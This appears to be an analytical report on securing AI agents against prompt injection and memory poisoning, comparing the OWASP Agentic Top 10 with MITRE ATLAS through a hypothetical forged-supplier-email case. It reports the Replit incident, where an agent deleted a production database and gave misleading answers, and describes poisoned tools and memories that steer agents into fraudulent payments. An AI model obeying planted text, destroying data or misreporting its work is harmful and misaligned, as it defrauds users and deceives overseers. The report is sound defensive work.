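### Recovering after an attack

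Very little of the published work covers what to do after an attack succeeds. Truong-Le and colleagues sorted the 452 safeguards by purpose:

| Type of safeguard | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | 247 | Lists of approved tools, checks on incoming content |
| Detective | 141 | Injection detectors, monitoring of tool calls |
| Containment | 48 | Sandboxes, limited permissions, human approval |
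| Corrective | 14 | Removing poisoned memories, restoring earlier software |
| Recovery | 2 | Cancelling credentials, warning others who may be affected |

These numbers are approximate because the two coders initially agreed on the type of safeguard 69% of the time (kappa 0.41), well below their agreement on classes of attack. Still, no plausible reclassification would close the gap between the 388 safeguards for preventing or detecting attacks and the 16 for dealing with the consequences.

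If the office manager discovers that the purchasing agent has paid a false account for Northgate, the manager first has to cancel the agent's access to the payment system and ask the bank to recover the money. Someone then has to find the forged letter, every note the agent wrote after reading it, and every message that carried the false account number to other agents, because deleting only the letter could leave copies of the number that cause another payment.

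Provenance records would make this search much easier, because they show which notes depend on the letter. Without them, the company may have to restore the whole memory from a backup made before the letter arrived. That would remove every genuine note added since, and it works only if someone can find out when the attack began. Attacks that stay hidden for weeks are therefore harder to undo, and a company that keeps backups for only seven days might have no clean copy left.

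### Contain it, or make it rare?

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* advises developers to treat the model as untrusted. On this view, training is useful, but an agent is safe only if it cannot do serious harm even when an injection succeeds. Nasr and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this view, since most of the defences they tested had looked nearly perfect before the attackers adapted.

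Anthropic's results support a more hopeful view. On its browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate was 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5, which came out two months later. Progress has been uneven, since the rate against Mythos 5 there was 29.7%. But no attack succeeded against Mythos 5 with auto mode on, so safeguards outside the model can make up for much of the model's weakness.

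Anthropic adds that its adaptive tests deliberately favour attackers, because real attackers usually do not know exactly which system they face, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. This is a fair point about an attack on one company, but it is weaker for popular products, because an attacker can practise on them in private before putting the best text on a page that thousands of agents will read.

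The two views differ less about the measurements than about what counts as good enough. If *N* hostile texts reach an assistant's users in a year, each succeeds with probability *p*, and each success costs *L*, the expected loss is

*N* × *p* × *L*

Training and detectors reduce *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds, and containment reduces *L*, the harm a successful attack can do. At a success rate of 0.2%, a million hostile texts would produce 2,000 successful attacks. That might be acceptable if the worst result were a bad restaurant recommendation, but not if each attack could empty a bank account.

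Containment should therefore come first for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and the release of private data. Existing tests do not justify relying on the model alone for these. If the 2,000 successful attacks were thefts, halving *p* would still leave 1,000, whereas requiring the user's approval before the assistant could pay a new account would give the attacker a second obstacle every time. Training matters most where permissions cannot help, such as when an agent has to judge a seller's claims or decide which of Priya's requests to follow.

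## How far security frameworks have formalised these attacks

Security organisations publish frameworks that name these attacks, so that a company that suffers one can report it and look for similar cases. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of serious security risks in web applications, published a list for AI agents in December 2025. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Baek and colleagues compare both with academic surveys and describe them as practical aids for working out what could go wrong.

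### Six tests

Formalisation can range from naming an attack to legally requiring companies to defend against it. Six tests help show how far a framework has gone. They are an informal scale for this comparison, and no standards body uses them.

1. Does the framework name the attack?
2. Is the definition clear enough for two analysts to classify the same case alike?
3. Does the attack have an identifier and examples?
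4. Does the framework place it in a sequence?
5. Does it come with a test or a metric?
6. Does anyone have to comply?

| Test | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes, in ten broad categories | Yes, in many narrow techniques |
| Clear definition | Partly, because the categories overlap | Partly, because some techniques overlap and others leave gaps |
| Identifier and examples | Yes, with named incidents for six categories at launch | Yes, with case studies and a rating of the evidence |
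| Sequence | No | Partly, because it groups techniques under tactics that resemble stages |
| Test or metric | Partly, through a link to a scoring system | Partly, through early scripts that imitate attacks |
| Legal force | No | No |

Both frameworks do best on names and identifiers, and worst on the tests that would let a company prove it is protected.

### OWASP's ten categories

OWASP (2025) released its top 10 list for agentic applications on 10 December after more than a year of work, with input from over 100 researchers, companies and other contributors. It builds on a longer catalogue of agent threats and mitigations, which OWASP updated at the same time to match. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), names an incident for six of the ten categories.

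| Category | What goes wrong | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or passes on too much authority | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt or agent from outside brings in harmful behaviour | An exploit involving GitHub's MCP tools |
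| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory, a document store or the context misleads the agent | An attack on Gemini's memory |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
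| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because they trust the agent | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | Replit, a coding platform whose agent deleted a database |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that "these are not theoretical risks", but their examples support this unevenly. Microsoft knew of no EchoLeak attacks on its customers. Four categories have no named incident, and for three of those the research evidence is also thin: communication between agents, cascading failures, and manipulation of the person who approves an action.

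The list also mixes attacks with accidents such as the Replit case, which involved no attacker. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, reports in the slides *Agentic Security* that the agent invented a maintenance task, deleted the company's production database and then gave misleading answers about it. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives both ambiguous prompts and poisoned inputs as causes of tool misuse. Including both makes sense for a company that wants to prevent harm from any cause. But a count of ASI02 cases would include accidents, so it would not be comparable with Truong-Le and colleagues' figures, which exclude ordinary errors.

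Some of the boundaries between categories were still unsettled when the list came out. In the January slides, ASI01 is "Agent Goal Hijack" in one place and "Agent Behavior Hijack" in another, while ASI06 is both "Memory & Context Injection" and "Memory & Context Poisoning". The slide on cascading failures also repeats the explanation from the memory poisoning slide almost word for word, which is probably a copying mistake. The different names for ASI01 matter more, because an attack can change an agent's behaviour without changing its goal, as the fake laboratory ranking did when it led the purchasing agent to the wrong chair.

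ASI06, OWASP's category for memory poisoning, is hard to separate clearly from ordinary prompt injection. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the category explains that the difference is persistence. The example is Cisco's MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code. A programmer copied a project, let the agent help and approved installing software the project needed. Harmful text then reached the agent's stored memory and its hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points. From there it could affect other projects, even after the computer restarted. Anthropic closed that route by removing users' memories from the system prompt.

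Sotiropoulos's definition of ASI06 covers the agent's current context as well as persistent information. A false statement on a web page enters that context, so an analyst could file almost any indirect injection under ASI06. Persistence would be a good dividing line if the definition were limited to it.

### What ATLAS adds

ATLAS has two main levels. A *tactic* is something the attacker wants to achieve, such as stealing data, and a *technique* is a way to achieve it. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems.

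MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for version 5.0.0, in October 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques as of November. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on 14 of the agent techniques and sub-techniques added in 2025. Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) labels many techniques by the kind of system they apply to, including "Agentic AI".

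These are the main entries in the two frameworks for the parts of an agent that attackers target:

| Part of the agent | OWASP | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No separate category | AI Agent Clickbait; AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) |
| Goals | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), which covers the method rather than the goal |
| Memory | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), with the sub-techniques Memory (.000) and Thread (.001) |
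| Actions | ASI02, ASI03, ASI04 and ASI05 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110); Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0011.002) |

**Perception.** OWASP classifies hidden instructions as goal hijacking (ASI01), so its list does not record how the text escaped a person's notice. A cloaked page, a deceptive font and a plain request in a forum post would all be ASI01 if they changed the agent's goal, although they need different defences.

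ATLAS is more specific and includes a technique called AI Agent Clickbait, which Zenity describes as web pages, documents or buttons designed to influence a machine's decision rather than a person's. Zenity's examples include links presented as a required next step, as in the attackers' posts in WASP.

MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers content that an attacker places where an agent's tool will retrieve it. The definition includes false or misleading information, even if it contains no instructions. But the content has to be on the victim's own system, so a forged letter in a company's document store would qualify, while the fake ranking on a seller's website would not.

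**Memory.** MITRE ATLAS defines memory more clearly than OWASP does because it separates memory that lasts into future chats from the thread of the current chat. Its *Memory* entry covers only changes that persist to later sessions. The parent entry, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, is less consistent. It describes a persistent change in the agent's behaviour, but one of its two methods affects only the current thread.

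**Actions.** MITRE's ATLAS splits poisoned tools awkwardly between two entries. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers an attacker compromising a harmless tool that the agent already has, and *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers a victim invoking a tool that is already poisoned.

A rug pull, in which a tool's maker changes it after approval, arguably fits both entries. Two of the patterns that Wang and colleagues tested in *MCPTox* fit neither, because the attacker's tool was malicious from the start and never ran. Its description alone made the agent misuse a legitimate tool. Most analysts would probably still choose one of the two entries, but they might not choose the same one.

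The same attack is hard to classify under OWASP's list. The poisoned description came from outside, which suggests ASI04, but the agent also misused a legitimate tool, which suggests ASI02.

### A rating of the evidence

Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has given techniques a maturity level. *Feasible* means a technique has worked in research, *Demonstrated* means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and *Realized* means an attacker has used it in a real incident. OWASP's list would benefit from something similar, because its category names don't show that researchers discovered EchoLeak or that the list includes no incident for ASI07.

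Keeping the levels up to date is difficult. insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an unofficial copy of that ATLAS entry, lists the level as Demonstrated. But Microsoft has found companies trying to plant favourable memories in people's AI assistants. The technique would belong at the highest level if MITRE decided that a business seeking better recommendations is a "threat actor", the term in its definition.

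The levels also measure only whether something has happened, so one successful theft would make a technique Realized even if a thousand other attempts had failed.

### Do the tactics form a kill chain?

OWASP numbers its categories from 1 to 10, but the numbers don't mark the stages of an attack. For example, an attack can start with a poisoned tool (ASI04) and end with a hijacked goal (ASI01).

ATLAS is closer to a kill chain. Its 16 tactics include most of the stages in Brodt and colleagues' model, though not always with the same meaning:

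| Promptware stage | Nearest ATLAS tactic | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Initial Access | ATLAS also covers entry to a network or device |
| Privilege escalation | Privilege Escalation | ATLAS means higher permissions on a system, while Brodt and colleagues mean overcoming a model's refusal |
| Reconnaissance | Discovery | ATLAS keeps the word "reconnaissance" for research used to plan an attack |
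| Persistence | Persistence | ATLAS's own examples are poisoned training data and altered models |
| Command and control | Command and Control | None of importance |
| Lateral movement | Lateral Movement | ATLAS emphasises other systems in the same organisation |
| Actions on objective | Collection, Exfiltration and Impact | ATLAS divides the stage into three |

The separate tactics for reconnaissance and discovery remove a confusion between the research models, which use one word for both activities.

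The other seven tactics have no direct counterpart in the promptware model. They include preparing resources, gaining access to a model, stealing credentials and evading detection. MITRE defines *Execution* as running malicious code, so it does not necessarily cover the moment when a model starts to follow planted text, which the promptware model leaves out. For example, an agent that sends an email on a stranger's instructions may not run any malicious code.

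The ATLAS data files differ on whether the tactics have an order. The official file lists them by identifier, which mostly reflects when MITRE created them, so Impact comes before Privilege Escalation, and Lateral Movement, added in October 2025, comes last. In another format of the data, a separate object sets the order in which the tactics appear, according to dogesec's *ATLAS STIX Based Framework for AI*. A copy distributed by CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, stores each technique's tactic in a field called "kill_chain", a term for the successive stages of an attack.

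Some of the tactic definitions in ATLAS imply a sequence. MITRE describes discovery as something an attacker does after a compromise, and notes that attackers often steal data after collecting it. But it also says that persistence and privilege escalation often overlap, and that attackers combine execution with every other tactic. No tactic requires an earlier one. An analyst can use ATLAS to describe an attack in stages but has to work out the order from the evidence.

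### One attack under several labels

Suppose the office's purchasing agent reads an email that appears to come from Northgate, the furniture supplier. The email contains a new account number and an instruction to remember it as verified, and the agent saves a note. Three weeks later, a real invoice arrives from Northgate. The agent recalls the note, prepares a payment to the false account and tells the office manager that it has checked the details. The manager approves the payment, which goes to the attacker.

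| Step | OWASP | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the instruction in the email | ASI01, if this counts as a change of goal | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) |
| It saves the false account number | ASI06 | Memory (AML.T0080.000) |
| It recalls the note and prepares the payment | ASI06 again, and ASI02 | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| The manager trusts its account and approves | ASI09 | None of the entries described above |
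| The money leaves | No category, because this is the result | The Impact tactic |

The two frameworks agree most closely on the second step. Each has a specific label for a false entry in an agent's memory, which is progress because searching for either label should turn up similar cases. ATLAS also describes the last step well. Its definition of Impact includes business processes that look normal but have been altered by the attacker for their own benefit.

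The labels overlap in the other steps. Four labels on OWASP's list fit this one attack, and PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* links memory poisoning to three more on OWASP's older list for language-model applications: prompt injection (LLM01), data and model poisoning (LLM04), and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (LLM08). A thorough analyst could attach all seven to one stolen payment. Analysts also use several labels at once in real reports. According to Automation Switch's *How AI Agent Memory Gets Poisoned*, the ATLAS labels for the practice Microsoft found include both the Memory sub-technique and prompt injection.

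Applying several labels to an attack is harmless if everyone lists them all, but it becomes a problem when someone has to choose one, for example to count incidents by category. Sotiropoulos puts an almost identical example, in which a poisoned memory leads an assistant to vouch for a fraudulent supplier payment, under ASI09, but another analyst could just as reasonably choose ASI06.

One simple way to measure such disagreement is to divide the number of labels that two analysts share by the number that either of them used:

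agreement = |*A* ∩ *B*| ÷ |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose one analyst labels the payment ASI01 and ASI06, and another labels it ASI02, ASI06 and ASI09. They share one of the four labels, so their agreement is 0.25, although both recognised the poisoned memory. A rule for choosing the main label would help, such as Truong-Le and colleagues' rule of going by the decisive cause. Under that rule, this attack would probably belong to ASI06, with the manager's misplaced trust recorded as a consequence. Having independent analysts label the same cases would show how consistently people can apply OWASP's categories.

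The labels fit less well in the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers attacks on machine learning in general. Vectra AI lists its main classes as evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. An analyst could classify the payment as poisoning because the attacker planted false content, although poisoning has traditionally meant corrupting training data, and here the model is unchanged. The analyst could also classify it as abuse because the attacker turned a working agent to a new purpose. NIST's full taxonomy has finer divisions, but these four classes alone don't indicate that the case involved an agent's memory or a payment.

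None of these labels records the three-week delay. A company cleaning up after the attack needs to know when the false note arrived, what the agent wrote afterwards and when the note first had an effect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's classification is more useful here because it lists where each kind of attack can persist. An ordinary injection lasts for a session, while others last in a search index, a memory, a stolen access token or a channel for software updates. They also separate an attacker's *enablers*, such as gaining a lasting foothold, from *outcomes*, such as fraud. In those terms, the Northgate case is persistence followed by fraud.

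### Labels along four dimensions

Baek and colleagues, whose taxonomy appeared in September 2026, argue that a list of single categories hides how an attack moves through an agent. They describe each threat by four sets of labels:

*T* = ⟨*S*, *B*, *P*, *A*⟩

*S* is the part of the system affected, *B* the boundary that the attack crosses, *P* the security property that it violates and *A* the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested it. For the Northgate payment, the first three sets might be:

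- *S*: memory and knowledge; action and tools
- *B*: between the agent and its environment; between the agent and a person
- *P*: the integrity of stored knowledge; the integrity of authorised actions; human oversight

This separates how an attack gets in from the damage it does, which OWASP's categories mix. For instance, ASI04 describes where a problem comes from, while ASI08 describes what happens afterwards. It also makes cases easier to compare. Baek and colleagues describe two attacks that pass between agents. One changes the agents' answers and the other extracts private data, but a scheme based only on the boundary would treat them as the same.

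The extra detail gives analysts more labels to disagree about. Baek and colleagues sort threats into 32 families, while OWASP uses ten categories. The labels for the 32 families deliberately leave out sequence and cause, so the description above would be the same if the agent had paid first and saved the note afterwards.

### How much testing stands behind the categories

A category in a framework may be based on many experiments or none. The 22 attack studies that Baek and colleagues examined closely suggest how uneven the evidence is.

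| Feature | Number |
|---|---|
| Studies that tested single agents | 16 of 22 |
| Studies that tested several agents together | 6 of 22 |
| Studies that tested a defence | 7 of 22 |
| Security benchmarks that use single agents | 10 of 11 |

The last row adds less than it seems to, because ten of the eleven benchmarks come from studies linked to the same 22. Requiring published materials also excludes some good experiments, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge. Allowing for those limits, the pattern matches OWASP's examples, with a good deal of evidence about injections, memory and tools, and much less about ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09.

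Tests of systems with several agents do not support simple advice either. In one study, agents connected in a chain were especially vulnerable to an attacker who tampered with their messages. In another, chains were among the arrangements that leaked the least private data. The results are compatible because the attackers had different powers and aims, but a framework that gave blanket advice for or against chains would be wrong about one of these attacks.

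Baek and colleagues also propose three levels of success, which the frameworks could adopt:

- *Model compromise:* the attacker's text changes the model's response.
- *Agent compromise:* it changes the agent's goal, stored state, plan or choice of action.
- *System impact:* it causes a harmful change that someone can verify outside the model.

In the Northgate case, the agent reaches the second level when it saves the false number and the third when the money leaves. OWASP's and MITRE's definitions of memory poisoning do not set the level at which it counts as an incident. One company could report an ASI06 incident whenever its agent saves a suspicious note, and another only after a loss. The first company would appear to have a far worse problem, even if it just kept better records.

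Researchers need to be equally careful about how long an attack lasts. A task with many steps, a message passed between agents and a memory that survives into a new session are different things to test, so Baek and colleagues recommend recording what the agent retained between the stages of an attack and whether the attacker's influence survived the end of a task or session. The label "ASI06" on an incident report doesn't include this information. It also omits what researchers have to record so that someone else can repeat the test, namely the versions of the model and tools, the agent's permissions and the initial contents of its memory.

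### From categories to tests

A framework is more useful when companies can test themselves against it. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes scripts that imitate attacks so that defenders can practise on their own systems. The first scripts use prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the user choose the model. MITRE planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its existing software for imitating attacks. A chatbot is a sensible place to begin, but these tests would not show whether an agent acts on a poisoned memory weeks later.

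MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques that links attacks to defences through the digital objects both affect, such as files and programs. Its pages for the ATLAS entries on memory, context and tools do not list any such objects yet, so defenders cannot use these links to get from a poisoned memory to a specific defence. They can still consult ATLAS's own list of mitigations, which had 32 entries in November 2025.

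OWASP links its list to a separate scoring system for AI vulnerabilities and offers code samples and a practice platform called FinBot. These can help a team rank its problems and train its staff, but they do not set a minimum level of protection that an agent must meet.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose several measurements that a company could calculate from records of what its agents did. They include an Unsafe Action Rate, a Policy Adherence Rate and a Time-to-Contain, which measures how quickly defenders stop an attack. Noticing the false Northgate note before the next invoice would improve a company's Time-to-Contain, but not its attack success rate. The measurements would work across companies only if people agreed on what counts as unsafe, since a payment of £390 to a new supplier might be routine in one office and forbidden in another.

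### Who has to comply

OWASP's list and ATLAS are voluntary, although a customer could write either into a contract. OWASP has announced an "Adoption Challenge" that offers organisations recognition and certification for implementing its Top 10. It also consulted public bodies, including NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. NIST's lead on adversarial AI sat on OWASP's review board. Their involvement gives the list some authority, but does not mean that these bodies endorsed it.

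Governments have moved more slowly on agents. The UK published a voluntary code of practice for AI security in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, has since based an international standard on it. Sotiropoulos, who wrote the guide to implementing the code, reported a year later that an addendum on agents was still in progress.

The EU's AI Act does have legal force, but it is much less specific. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions poisoned training data, poisoned model components and inputs designed to make a model err, but not prompt injection, agent memory or tools. A false note in an agent's memory is not training data, so a regulator would have to rely on Article 15's general requirement. Article 15 probably would not cover the office's purchasing agent, because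 the Act reserves the high-risk label for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

Companies are therefore bound only by general law, since the detailed frameworks are voluntary. A regulator could change this by accepting compliance with a detailed standard as evidence that a company has met its legal duty. The standard would first have to be good enough, and security specialists disagree about whether categorising attacks early helps or hinders.

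### A shared vocabulary or a premature checklist?

Supporters of early categories point out that people cannot share warnings about something they have no name for. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, found in its assessment *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call their list a shared language and report that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services refer to OWASP's earlier work on agents. This is OWASP's own account of its influence, but it suggests that companies wanted a shared language.

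The memory labels support this argument. SpAIware, MemoryTrap and companies' requests that assistants remember them had different targets and motives, and their discoverers gave them different names, but all three fit AML.T0080.000. A defender who looks up that identifier can learn from all three cases.

The opposing concern is that frameworks fix the names of attacks before anyone understands them. ATLAS gained 18 techniques, an increase of 27%, between its October and November 2025 versions. If a company had built its checks around the October version, they would have been out of date within weeks. Counts also become harder to compare over time, since a rise in recorded cases of memory poisoning may only mean that analysts now have a label for them.

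OWASP can add a category to its top ten only by dropping another or merging two. Attacks on perception currently have no category of their own, so an auditor who works through the list may never check whether the agent sees text that its user cannot.

Certification would make these problems worse if it rewarded companies for having some defence against each category. Suppose the office's supplier of agent software has to show that it protects against ASI06. It installs a filter that blocks requests to save something to memory, and an auditor approves it. The supplier would then be certified, but its agent would still be vulnerable because the filter misses anything the agent saves without being asked.

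A list's guidance on priorities can mislead readers who take it too literally. Sotiropoulos rates the "risk complexity" of built-in assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot as low, because attackers can only manipulate them or make them leak data. EchoLeak was a leak from that product, and Microsoft rated it as severe. The two ratings do not conflict, because Sotiropoulos is rating how complicated the risks are, but a hurried manager could read "low" as "safe". In the same slides, Sotiropoulos tries to prevent box-ticking by matching different kinds of agent to different categories, recommending regular attack exercises and warning against treating assurance as a one-off task.

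The evidence favours using these categories now for records and warnings, but not yet as a standard of protection. A wrong label on an incident report is easy to correct if the report also describes what happened, but a wrong category in a certificate or a law is much harder to change, and companies will have spent money complying with it. A useful record of the Northgate payment would give the ATLAS identifier and version, the date of each step, and how far the attack got, so that another analyst could reclassify the case when the categories change.
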